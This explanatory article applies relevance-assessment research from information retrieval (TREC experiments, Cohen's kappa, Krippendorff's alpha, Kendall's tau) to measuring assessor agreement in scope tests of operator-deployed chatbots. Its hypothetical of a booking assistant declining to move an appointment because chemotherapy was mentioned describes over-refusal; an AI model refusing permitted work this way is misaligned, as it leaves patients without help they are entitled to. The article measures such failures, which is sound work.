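# Measuring topical relevance reliably in tests of whether chatbots stay within scope

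## Scope, relevance and agreement between assessors

Many organisations deploy a chatbot for one purpose, such as answering questions about bank accounts or booking appointments at a clinic. The organisation, called the operator, decides what the chatbot should handle and writes this down as a scope policy, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user's message. A scope test sends the chatbot requests from inside and outside its purpose and counts how often it responds as the policy requires. The count depends on how people first classify the requests, and people who have read the same policy do not always agree on which ones belong.

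A clinic might have a policy that its assistant helps patients to book, move and cancel appointments and gives no medical advice. A patient with a blood test on Tuesday morning asks whether to fast beforehand. One assessor (a person who labels requests or responses) marks the question out of scope because whether to eat before a test is a medical matter. Another marks it in scope because receptionists who book blood tests routinely pass on the preparation instructions, and a patient who has eaten breakfast may have to book again. A third marks it partly in scope because the assistant may mention that some blood tests require fasting and point to the appointment letter, but should not tell this patient, who may have diabetes, to skip a meal. None of them has misread the policy, but the clinic did not think of this question when writing it. The question is a contested request, one that informed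 assessors label differently after reading the same policy.

Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines, met this difficulty in the 1960s. They test a search engine by asking people which documents are relevant to a query, and they found that people disagree. They have since developed ways to measure the disagreement and to work out which conclusions it makes unreliable. Much of this work, but not all, applies to scope tests.

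### Two labels and two failures

Every scope test rests on two judgments. The scope label records whether the user's request is in scope, out of scope or partly in scope. The adherence label records whether the chatbot handled the request as the policy requires. That normally means giving a helpful answer to an in-scope request, but operators differ in how they want out-of-scope requests handled. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), a set of dialogues for training and testing chatbots on staying on topic, allows the chatbot either to decline or to guide the user tactfully back to the subject.

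A chatbot can fail by answering a request that is out of scope, as when the booking assistant interprets a patient's test results. It can also fail by declining a request that is in scope, which is over-refusal. An assistant that will not move an appointment because the patient mentioned chemotherapy over-refuses. Each failure has its own rate:

out-of-scope answer rate = out-of-scope requests answered ÷ all out-of-scope requests

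over-refusal rate = in-scope requests declined ÷ all in-scope requests

A chatbot that declines everything never answers out of scope but refuses every in-scope request, so neither the out-of-scope answer rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone. Pooling them into one accuracy figure is worse. Only 11% of the turns in Sreedhar and colleagues' data are off-topic, so a chatbot that answered everything would be right on 89% of turns despite answering every off-topic one. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore score off-topic and on-topic turns separately.

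The scope labels determine both the denominator of each rate and whether a response counts as correct. If an assessor changes the fasting question from out of scope to in scope, the question moves from one rate's denominator to the other's, and every chatbot's response to it is scored the opposite way. A refusal that had counted as correct becomes an over-refusal, and an answer that had counted as a failure becomes a success.

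Assessors can disagree about adherence labels even when they all accept the scope label. Suppose the fasting question is out of scope and the assistant replies that it cannot give medical advice, but that most people fast for eight to twelve hours before a cholesterol test. The reply contains both a refusal and an answer, so an assessor who looks for a refusal could label it adherent, while one who looks for advice could label it a violation.

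### What a scope test shares with a test collection

Search researchers compare systems on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of queries, a fixed set of documents, and relevance judgments that record which documents people found relevant to each query. The best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. A query alone is a poor statement of what somebody wants. *Relevance Judgment Convergence Degree* (Zhu, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2022), a study of inconsistent assessors, adds a note to the query "jaguar" saying that the searcher wants the animal, and one to "saturn" saying that the searcher wants the planet. TREC attaches a paragraph called the narrative, which explains what counts as relevant. The narrative for topic 336, titled "Black Bear Attacks", specifies material on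 the causes of such attacks and on the methods that wildlife officials have tried against them. The wording still leaves unclear whether an article about grizzlies counts.

The parts of a scope test line up with the parts of a test collection as follows.

| Test collection | Scope test |
|---|---|
| Information need, written out as a query and narrative | Scope policy |
| Document | User's request |
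| Relevance judgment | Scope label |
| Search systems under comparison | Models under comparison |
| Documents that a system returns | Requests that a model answers |

In both cases, each system applies one written standard to many texts and separates those that meet it from those that do not. An assessor who decides whether a text about grizzlies is relevant to the topic of black bears is doing much the same work as one who decides whether a question about fasting is within the scope of booking.

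Scope tests differ from TREC in who has the right to decide. In TREC, the person who writes a topic also judges the documents for it, on the principle that a need belongs to whoever has it. Saracevic (2007), reviewing thirty years of relevance research, quotes the information scientist Don Swanson as saying that "the requester is the final arbiter". In a scope test, the patient has the need, the clinic has the authority to set the scope, and the assessors have neither. A request can matter a great deal to the patient and still be out of scope because the clinic wants it to be. The clinic can also settle the fasting question for every future assessor by adding a sentence to the policy ("pass on the standard preparation instructions for any test the patient has booked"). A searcher often can't settle questions this way, because someone still learning about bears may not know yet whether grizzlies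 are of interest. Some disagreement about scope is therefore a fixable fault in the policy, but it takes experiments to find out how much, since each new sentence creates borderline cases of its own.

A second difference is what the labels cover. Search systems return documents from a fixed set, so one relevance judgment can be reused for every system that retrieves the document. Chatbots write a new response each time. The scope label on a request can also be reused, but an adherence label applies only to one response by one model. Testing nine models on 1,000 requests therefore requires 1,000 scope labels and 9,000 adherence labels. The number of adherence labels needed is the main reason for having another language model assign them.

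Operators also need reliable absolute scores, which search researchers can mostly do without. A researcher with a new ranking method wants to know whether it beats the old one, and experiments with repeated judging have found that such comparisons mostly hold up when assessors disagree, even though the scores themselves shift. A clinic choosing between two models can use a comparison too, but to decide whether to deploy the better one at all, it needs to know whether the assistant gives medical advice to one patient in ten or one in a thousand. The findings about comparisons are not evidence that this rate can be measured reliably.

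### Topical relevance and usefulness

Assessors also disagree because "relevant" has several meanings. In Saracevic's analysis, a thing P is relevant to a thing Q with respect to some property R, to a degree S. In search, P is typically a document and Q an information need. In a scope test, P is the request, Q is the policy, and S is the grade on the assessor's scale. The disagreement is over R, which people seldom state.

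Saracevic distinguishes five kinds of relevance. System relevance is the match that an algorithm computes between a query and a document. Topical relevance means that a text is about the subject on which the reader needs information. Cognitive relevance depends on what the reader already knows and can understand, situational relevance on whether the text helps with the problem at hand, and affective relevance on the reader's goals and satisfaction. The review also discusses an account by Dagobert Soergel that nests three of these. A text is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question, pertinent if the reader can also understand and use it, and has utility if it also gives the reader something new. A leaflet on blood tests in a language the patient cannot read is topically relevant but not pertinent.

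Saracevic describes a second school, which does not put topic first and holds that people find texts relevant by inference even where the subjects do not match. If a patient tells the booking assistant "my car has broken down on the ring road", the message is about a car, but any receptionist would understand it as a request to move the appointment. The fasting question is the opposite case, since it concerns the blood test that the assistant booked. An assessor who goes by subject will mark the car message out of scope and the fasting question in scope, while one who goes by what the user wants done may well reverse both labels.

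Scope policies make the confusion likely because they tend to restrict both the subject of a request and the type of help a chatbot can give. "Appointments" names a subject, but "no medical advice" rules out a type of help on any subject, so an assessor cannot apply it by asking what the request is about.

Mizzaro (1998), in *How many relevances in information retrieval*, goes further and treats each kind of relevance as a point in a four-dimensional space. The first dimension is what the judge is assessing, which can be a surrogate such as a title or abstract, the whole document, or the information a reader gets from it. The second is what the judge compares it with, which can be the user's real need, the need as the user perceives it, the request in ordinary language, or the query in the form the system accepts. The third is time, because needs change as people learn. The fourth has three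 components: topic, task (what the user will do with the material), and context, which includes what the user already knows or can afford.

A query can differ greatly from the need behind it. In Mizzaro's example, a professor assigns a student a ten-page paper on practical applications of artificial intelligence to information filtering. The student has only a vague idea of what filtering is and thinks the subject is information retrieval. The student asks a librarian for "documents about applications of artificial intelligence to information retrieval", dropping the word "practical", and the librarian types "artificial intelligence AND information retrieval". A document can match that query perfectly and be useless for the paper. The same can happen when an operator writes a system prompt. What the clinic needs from its assistant, what the manager believes it needs, and what the manager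 types into the system prompt may all differ, and assessors see only the prompt.

According to Mizzaro, the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s and later TREC measured a kind of relevance near the bottom of the order, judging a surrogate against a request by topic alone. Users care about a kind much further up the order, which is how well the information they receive meets their real need, given the topic, task and context. Mizzaro suspects that the closer researchers try to get to the user's own relevance, the less well they can measure it. A scope test faces the same choice. Assessors may agree fairly well on whether a request is about appointments, but the operator needs to know whether the clinic would want its assistant to deal with it.

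Grading relevance on more scales does not necessarily improve a scope test. In INEX, an evaluation campaign for search in structured documents, assessors graded each passage on two scales, exhaustivity and specificity. *Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX* argues that both scales measure topical relevance and that neither measures how useful a passage is for the reader's task. A scope test that added a second topical scale to measure usefulness would have the same problem.

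A relevance judgment also has properties separate from the relevance being judged. Mizzaro lists the kind of judge, the versions of the document and the information need that the judge worked from, and the time of judging. For a scope label, the equivalent is to record who labelled the request, whether they saw the whole conversation or only the last message, and which version of the policy they used. Without this record, a later reader cannot tell whether two assessors disagreed or answered different questions.

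### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors, A and B, each label 1,000 user turns as on-topic or off-topic. Each marks 110 turns off-topic, the same 11% share as in Sreedhar and colleagues' data, and 60 of these turns are marked off-topic by both. Then A alone marks 50 turns off-topic, B alone marks another 50, and both label the remaining 840 on-topic.

Percent agreement is the share of items with matching labels:

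Pₒ = (60 + 840) / 1,000 = 0.90

Overlap, which statisticians know as the Jaccard coefficient, leaves out the items that neither assessor marked:

overlap = marked by both / marked by either = 60 / (60 + 50 + 50) = 0.375

Search researchers favour overlap because nearly all the documents in a large collection are irrelevant to any given query, and assessors easily agree about those. Overlap depends on which label one counts, so a report of it has to name the label. For the on-topic label, the same two assessors have an overlap of 840/940, or 0.89.

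Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that the assessors would reach by chance if each kept the same label frequencies but distributed the labels at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The assessors would both choose off-topic with probability 0.11 × 0.11 and both choose on-topic with probability 0.89 × 0.89, so Pₑ = 0.0121 + 0.7921 = 0.8042. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8042) / (1 − 0.8042), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean agreement below chance.

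The figures 90%, 0.49 and 0.375 are all correct for the same 1,000 turns. An example shows what they mean for a chatbot's score. A chatbot that declined exactly the 110 turns B marked as off-topic would be perfect by B's labels. By A's labels, it would answer 50 of 110 off-topic turns, an out-of-scope answer rate of 45%, and over-refuse 50 of 890 on-topic turns.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which is unsuitable when the labels are grades. Weighted kappa gives each pair of grades i and j a penalty w and compares the observed penalties with those expected by chance:

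weighted κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The o terms are the observed shares of items with grades i and j, and the e terms are the shares expected by chance. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between the grades, scaled so that the largest penalty is 1. On the scale of in scope, partly in scope and out of scope, the penalty is 0.25 for confusing neighbours and 1 for confusing the extremes. Suppose two assessors grade 100 requests, and each uses the three grades 50, 30 and 20 times, in that order. If they agree on 60 requests and are one grade apart on the other 40, unweighted kappa is 0.35 and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.67. Both figures come from the same grades, which is a good reason to state the weights. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of these coefficients, think that weighted measures suit many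 annotation tasks better than plain kappa, but concede that the weights make the value even harder to interpret.

With more than two assessors there are several extensions, which Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, traces to work by Fleiss, Light, Krippendorff and Conger between 1970 and 1980. Fleiss' kappa keeps the form of Cohen's and changes its ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the chance that two assessors picked at random from those who labelled an item gave it the same label. For N items, R assessors per item, and Rᵢₖ assessors who put item i into category k, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) writes it as:

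Pₒ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ Rᵢₖ(Rᵢₖ − 1) / (R(R − 1))

Chance agreement is Pₑ = Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of all labels that fall in category k. If five assessors split three to two on the fasting question, only 4 of the 10 pairs agree, so the item's observed agreement is 0.4. A majority vote would label the question "in scope" and hide the split.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

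α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ = (1/n) Σᵤ [1/(mᵤ − 1)] Σ δ²(a, b), summing over ordered pairs of labels a and b on the same item u

Dₑ = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ δ²(a, b), summing over ordered pairs of labels anywhere in the data

Item u has mᵤ labels, n is the total number of labels on items with at least two, and δ² is a distance between labels. For unordered categories, δ² is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For numerical grades, it can be the squared difference, which gives larger disagreements more weight. Alpha can be calculated when labels are missing, so it suits a test in which some requests have two assessors and others five. In the example of 1,000 turns, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are both 0.49, the same as Cohen's kappa, because the two assessors assign each label at the same rate. The coefficients differ more when one assessor is stricter than another.

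### Why rare labels pull the measures apart

When both assessors apply a label to the same share p of the items, and disagree on a share d, Cohen's formula reduces to:

κ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

The denominator is the disagreement expected by chance. It peaks at 0.5 when half the items carry the label and shrinks towards zero as the label becomes rare. At p = 0.11 it is about 0.196, so disagreement on 10% of the turns is about half of what random labelling would give, and kappa is about 0.5. When half the turns carry the label, the same 10% is a fifth of the chance level and kappa is 0.80.

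Percent agreement has the opposite defect: it rises as the label gets rarer, even if the assessors are no more consistent. If each assessor applies the label to 10 turns in 1,000, with 5 in common, they agree on 99% of turns, but kappa is still about 0.49 and overlap is 0.33. In the original example, an assessor who marked every turn on-topic without reading it would agree with a diligent colleague on 89% of turns, with a kappa of zero.

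In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) describe kappa as the de facto standard for language annotation and warn that researchers had largely neglected the effects of rare categories (prevalence) and of differing label frequencies (bias). Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes in 1990 that show these effects. The first is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. The second is that kappa can be higher when assessors differ systematically in how strictly they read the policy. Suppose two assessors agree on 60 of 100 requests. If each accepts 70, kappa is 0.05. If one accepts 70 and the other 30, kappa rises to 0.31, although agreement is still 60%.

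Several statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared a number of them over 14 made-up tables. One of these, PABAK, is kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, and equals 2Pₒ − 1. Gwet's AC1 changes the estimate of chance agreement to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two assessors put in one category. Bangdiwala's B divides the sum of the squared counts of agreement by the sum, over the categories, of the products of the two assessors' totals. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend B because it stays close to the observed agreement and largely avoids both paradoxes, though this is a doubtful advantage in a scope test. The table below applies the measures to three pairs of assessors, with each pair agreeing on 900 of 1,000 turns.

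| Off-topic turns marked by each / shared | Agreement | Overlap | Cohen's κ | PABAK | AC1 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 450 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 110 / 60 | 90% | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50 / 0 | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The assessors in the last row never agree that a turn is off-topic, yet they get the highest AC1 and B scores. There is a case for such coefficients when both categories matter equally and one happens to be rare. But in a scope test, the off-topic turns are usually the rare ones, and they are the reason for running the test.

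Cicchetti and Feinstein's older suggestion, to report agreement on each category separately, fits better. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared off-topic marks divided by both assessors' total off-topic marks, here 120/220, or 0.55. The same calculation for on-topic turns gives 0.94. Positive agreement also equals the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that one assessor would get if the other's labels were the answer key. When a model scores well above 0.55 for detecting off-topic turns on such a key, it has matched that one assessor better than a second assessor could, and the excess over 0.55 may have little to do with the scope policy.

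A published audit shows how much the measures can differ in practice. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser on a person's behalf. Its labels are structured similarly to those of a scope test, although it is not one. For each requirement of a task, an automated judge (the language model GPT-5.6-terra) recorded whether the user had raised it, whether the agent had engaged with it, and whether the agent had met it. Two human annotators, told not to look at the judge's labels, then labelled the outputs for 22 of the 74 tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported agreement and kappa using Cohen's formula.

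| Judgment | Agreement with the judge | Cohen's κ | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 86.2% and 88.2% | 0.72 and 0.75 | 51% and 53% |
| Raised | 88.1% and 84.7% | 0.47 and 0.20 | 78% and 81% |
| Engaged | 97.2% and 95.9% | 0.55 and 0.30 | 94% and 94% |

Agreement on "raised" and "engaged" ranges from 84.7% to 97.2%, but the kappas range from 0.20 to 0.55. Li and colleagues attribute this to high chance agreement, since the judge marked 82.6% of requirements as raised and 95.8% as engaged. The labels for "met" are split much more evenly, and its kappa is far higher than the kappa for "engaged" even though its percentage agreement is lower. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives a rule of thumb that kappas above 0.6 show high agreement. "Met" meets that threshold with 86% agreement, while "engaged" falls below it despite 97% agreement.

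The audit includes too few negative cases to show that the judge is bad at recognising engagement. The judge found about 150 of 3,645 requirements not engaged, and the second annotator disagreed with it on about 150 requirements in all. A larger sample of requirements that are not engaged would be needed to test whether the judge detects them. The distinction may be hard for anyone to make, but the figures do not show how often the two annotators agreed with each other, because they compare each annotator only with the judge.

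Kappa is also unstable when the rare label has few examples. In the example of 1,000 turns, if the assessors had agreed on 70 off-topic turns instead of 60, agreement would have risen from 90% to 92% and kappa from 0.49 to 0.59. Li and colleagues' two annotators differ by 3.4 percentage points on "raised" and by 0.27 in kappa.

The same audit also shows the reverse, low agreement with a respectable coefficient. The annotators rated user satisfaction from 1 to 5 and matched the simulated user's rating exactly on only about 37% of outputs. Their quadratic-weighted kappas were still 0.37 and 0.44, because nearly four in five ratings were within one point of each other.

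Such gaps can also arise, apart from rare labels, when one figure describes a majority vote and the other describes individuals. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the majority view of five crowd workers matched TREC's own assessors on 77% of yes-or-no judgments, while Fleiss' kappa for individual workers and assessors was 0.195. Voting cancels much of the individual variation, so a test that labels by majority but reports individual agreement understates how consistent its labels are. Reporting only the majority, however, hides which requests the assessors disagreed on.

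### Comparing rankings

Agreement coefficients concern labels. To find out whether a change of labels alters the order of the models, researchers use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same systems pair by pair:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

For n systems, C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a tau of 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Ties need a variant of the formula. A tau of 0.9 means that one pair in twenty is ordered differently in the two rankings. With five systems there are only ten pairs, so a single reversal lowers tau from 1 to 0.8, and no value in between is possible.

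Tau weights a reversal at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, although an operator who will deploy one model cares mainly about the top. It also depends only on the models' order, so it would still be 1 if new labels doubled every model's out-of-scope answer rate.

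## Experiments in which the same documents were judged again

The first attempt to compare two search systems by experiment, in the early 1950s, failed because the two groups involved could not agree on which documents were relevant. One group came from an agency of the US armed services and the other from the company Documentation Inc. Each indexed the same 15,000 documents in its own way, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results. The groups judged very different documents relevant. Even after each had reconsidered the other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 30.9%, and the test went no further. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, writes that later organisers learned to let a single judge decide what is relevant to each query.

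Using a single judge avoids disagreements over relevance, but another judge might have marked different documents as relevant, and a different system might then have ranked first. Researchers have tested this by asking several people to judge the same documents separately. They score every system on each set of judgments and compare the rankings.

### Experiments before TREC

Saracevic found seven such experiments. In the earliest, *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation* (Lesk and Salton, 1968), eight librarians or students wrote queries and judged a collection of abstracts against them. Each person then judged the abstracts for six queries written by others. Lesk and Salton compared three search methods on four sets of judgments: the query author's, the other judge's, the documents both accepted (the intersection) and the documents either accepted (the union). The methods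 ranked in the same order on all four sets.

In Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments, single words taken from the documents worked about as well as elaborate indexing schemes. Critics attributed this result to the relevance judgments, so in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, Cleverdon recalculated the results with three new sets of judgments from specialists in aerodynamics. The table compares both experiments with three later ones, by Kazhdan, by Burgin, and by Wallis and Thom, using the figures that Saracevic gives for them.

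| Experiment | Queries and collection | Methods compared | Agreement between judges | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton, 1968 | 48 queries, 1,268 abstracts in library science | 3 | 30% | None |
| Cleverdon, 1970 | 42 queries, aerodynamics | 19 | Not stated | Correlations of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94 with the original |
| Kazhdan, 1979 | 60 queries, 2,600 documents on electrical engineering | 7 | Not stated | None, with one exception |
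| Burgin, 1992 | 100 queries, 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis | 6 | 40% | None noticeable on average |
| Wallis and Thom, 1996 | 7 queries, 3,204 documents on computer science | 2 | 48% | The order changed |

Saracevic warns that these researchers measured agreement in different ways, so the percentages are hardly comparable. The last two rows are the most informative. Burgin used judgments from the researcher who wrote the queries, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Averaged over all 100 queries, each of the six methods performed about the same whoever had judged, but the differences on individual queries were often noticeable. Wallis and Thom averaged over only seven queries and compared two methods with similar scores. The ranking of those methods changed with the judges, even though the judges agreed with each other more than Burgin's did.

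### Recombining the judgments of three assessors

The best-known experiment, reported in Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, used TREC's own collections to examine whether TREC's rankings depended on who had judged the documents. TREC collections are too large to read in full for every topic, so assessors judge a pool, which in TREC-4 held the top 100 documents from each participating system. The author of each topic judged its pool. Two other assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents that the author had accepted and up to 200 that the author had rejected. There were 14 assessors in all, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide from a talk about the study. Voorhees dropped one of the 49 topics because one assessor found nothing relevant to it.

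Three judgments per document would allow three rankings, one for each column of judgments. Voorhees produced many more. TREC could have given any topic to any of the three assessors, so every mixture of their judgments is a set that TREC might have published. The procedure was:

1. For each of the 48 topics, choose one of its three assessors at random and take that person's judgments for the whole topic.
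2. Put the 48 choices together to make one complete set of judgments.
3. Score every system on this set and rank the systems.
4. Repeat with new random choices and compare the rankings.

There are 3⁴⁸ possible sets, about 8 × 10²², so Voorhees used a random sample, plus one set built from the unions of the assessors' choices and one built from the intersections. The score was mean average precision. To calculate it for one query, a researcher goes down a system's results and, at each relevant document, notes the share of documents so far that are relevant. The query's score is the average of these shares, counting a zero for each relevant document the system missed. The system's score is the mean over all queries.

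A swap occurs when system A scores higher than system B on one set of judgments and lower on another. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, who repeated Voorhees's experiment on a newer collection, calculate its probability as:

swap probability = min(a, b) / s

Here s is the number of sampled sets, a is the number on which A leads, and b is the number on which B leads. If A leads on 9,700 of 10,000 sets and B on 300, the swap probability is 0.03. Its maximum is 0.5, when each system leads half the time.

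### What happened to the TREC rankings

The topic authors' judgments overlapped with those of the two other assessors by 0.421 and 0.494, and the overlap among all three assessors was 0.30. The system rankings were far more alike than the judgments. NIST's slide *Consistency* gives a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of judgments. TREC-4 had 33 systems and therefore 528 pairs, so two rankings typically ordered about 16 pairs differently. Saracevic reports that the probability of such swaps was relatively small. A later paper by Parry and colleagues lists a tau of 0.890 for the study.

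In the TREC-6 experiment, the two groups of judges differed more. A team at the University of Waterloo had judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics while preparing its own entry. Its members had a different background from NIST's assessors and chose which documents to judge by searching interactively. They graded some documents as marginal, and Voorhees counted these as irrelevant. Overlap with the official judgments was 0.33, and the relative performance of 74 systems was again stable.

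NIST also applied the method to short answers, which are closer to what a chatbot produces. At TREC-8, three assessors judged systems' answers to factual questions. According to NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)*, the researchers sampled 100,003 of the 3¹⁹⁸ possible sets that use one assessor's judgments for each question, and built an adjudicated set as the gold standard. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings from the single-assessor sets, and of 0.956 between those rankings and the ranking from the adjudicated set. Adjudication, which is expensive, therefore changed the order of about one pair of systems in 45.

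The scores themselves were less stable. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees notes that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes, and concludes that only comparisons within one collection are meaningful. This is little help to an operator who needs a reliable absolute rate.

### Overlap depends on which documents people judge again

The overlaps of 0.421 and 0.494 are for the documents that the new assessors saw. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates that the overlaps would have been 0.295 and 0.350, about 30% lower, if the new assessors had judged the whole pool.

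The cause is how Voorhees drew the sample. On average, the new assessors saw 91% of the documents that the topic's author had accepted but only 14% of those that the author had rejected. The sample therefore left out most of the disagreements in which the author rejected a document that a new assessor would have accepted. When the results are extrapolated to the whole pool, one of the new assessors would have accepted 9.0% of the documents, and the author had rejected more than half of these (4.8% of the pool).

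An audit of a scope test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a clinic's first assessor marks 100 of 1,000 requests out of scope, and a colleague checks all 100 but only 50 of the other 900. The colleague will find nearly all the requests that the colleague thinks were wrongly excluded, but miss most of those that the first assessor should have excluded. The clinic has to count each disagreement among the 50 eighteen times, because those 50 requests represent 900.

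### Judges with less expertise

Voorhees's assessors were all experienced at judging for TREC. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, asked whether judges with different qualifications could replace one another. Their "gold standard" judges had written the topics and were experts in the task that the documents were needed for. "Silver standard" judges were task experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze standard" judges were neither topic writers nor task experts. Gold judges covered 33 topics and bronze judges covered 50. Agreement between the groups was low, and the choice of group changed both scores and rankings slightly but consistently.

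The consistency of the differences between assessors matters more than their size. Random differences between two assessors tend to cancel out as the number of queries grows. But if judges without expertise regularly accept documents that only look useful, a system that returns such documents scores higher than it should on every query, and adding queries makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

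Saracevic describes a 1967 experiment in which Rees and Schultz asked 153 people in seven groups to judge 16 documents on diabetes. Medical researchers agreed with each other on 58% of judgments, medical students on 50%, and medical librarians who did no searching on 40%. From this and similar studies, Saracevic tentatively concludes that experts agree more and accept fewer documents as relevant.

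For the booking assistant in the first section, the manager who wrote the scope policy would be a gold judge. A receptionist at another clinic would be silver, and a crowd worker who has only read the policy would be bronze. They might differ consistently on the fasting question, because receptionists know that patients ask it when they book.

### Fewer topics and weaker agreement

In a more recent TREC experiment, rankings were much less stable. Systems in the 2022 NeuCLIR track took queries in English and searched news articles in Chinese, Persian or Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) reports that another NIST assessor judged the documents again for 28 combinations of topic and language. The main measure was nDCG@20 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up the grades of a system's first 20 results, giving less weight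 to those lower down, and divides the total by the highest total possible, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

For the agreement figures in the table, a document counts as relevant if the assessor gave it one of the top two of four grades. The percentages and overlaps are calculated from Lawrie and colleagues' counts.

| | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics judged again | 12 | 8 | 8 |
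| Systems ranked | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Overlap | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Kendall's tau, nDCG@20 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Kendall's tau, recall in the top 100 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The Persian column is an extreme case of the rare-label problem. The official assessor accepted 90 of almost 6,000 documents, the other assessor accepted 47, and they had 11 in common.

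Lawrie and colleagues describe the correlations as strong or very strong and think that another assessor might not change the order of systems much. They add that so few topics leave more room for random variation than the full set would. Their conclusion is reasonable for Chinese, but the Persian tau of 0.65 means that about 310 of the 1,770 pairs of systems changed places. That is more than one in six, compared with about one in 32 in TREC-4. When systems were ranked by recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system found in its first 100 results, one pair in four changed places. Anyone choosing between two Persian search systems with similar scores had good reason to ask for a second assessor.

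### A newer collection and newer systems

Parry and colleagues chose the collection from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which differs from TREC-4 in several ways. Its 43 topics are queries from Bing's search logs and have no narratives, so assessors have to guess what the searcher wanted. The documents are short passages, which assessors grade as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or non-relevant. Researchers have used the collection for years to develop and compare systems, including systems built on language models. Parry and colleagues suspected that some of the systems had become fitted to the original assessors' opinions.

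Eight academics who work on search judged the passages again, in four pairs that each took one group of queries. They judged every passage that the original assessor had graded as at least related, and a sample of the others. Parry and colleagues define overlap as common judgments divided by all judgments, so their figures are only roughly comparable with Voorhees's. Comparisons that included the original assessor gave overlaps of 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades, and 0.45 to 0.48 when the grades were reduced to relevant and not relevant. The two new assessors in each pair agreed much better with each other, with overlaps of 0.42 to 0.63 on four grades and 0.71 to 0.89 on two. The new assessors shared instructions and working conditions that the original ones had not had, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

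Assessors disagreed partly because they had different ideas of who was asking. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined someone who wanted to know how a sibling's speech might be affected. The other, imagining a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types, rejected nearly every passage. Fleiss' kappa for this query was 0.06. To isolate this cause, Parry and colleagues also had assessors judge three queries with fixed narratives.

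The order of systems was much more stable than the grades. Parry and colleagues ranked the systems by nDCG@10, which is calculated from only the first ten results. Mean tau was 0.897 for sets of judgments that mixed original and new assessors, as Voorhees's had, and 0.879 when the original ranking was compared with rankings from new assessors alone. At these values, about one pair of systems in 20 and one in 17, respectively, switch order. Most systems' scores fell under the new judgments.

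The systems that changed rank most were built on large language models or trained to imitate them. In such systems, a fast method usually fetches candidate passages and a model then orders them. RankGPT, which prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 models to do the ordering, fell significantly in rank when GPT-4o reordered candidates from BM25, a word-matching method. It was more stable with candidates from ColBERT, a neural search model. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose in rank. Many systems that only match words barely changed rank.

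These results do not settle whether the systems were overfitted. GPT-4o's drop depended on which method had fetched the candidates, and Parry and colleagues think this is probably because models that reorder a list are sensitive to its initial order. RankZephyr's developers had trained it to be less sensitive to that order. The rank of the newest systems did depend more on the assessor than the overall tau suggests. Some pairs of systems also swapped places often despite a large difference in score, and many of these paired a system built on a large language model with one built on a smaller neural model.

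### A human ceiling

Parry and colleagues also treated the new assessors as search systems. They sorted the passages for each query by the new assessors' grades and scored the resulting list against the original judgments. Averaging the two assessors' grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, taking the higher grade gave 0.79, and taking the lower gave 0.76. The new assessors had read every passage in the sample, but they fell well short of a perfect score because the original assessors had graded differently.

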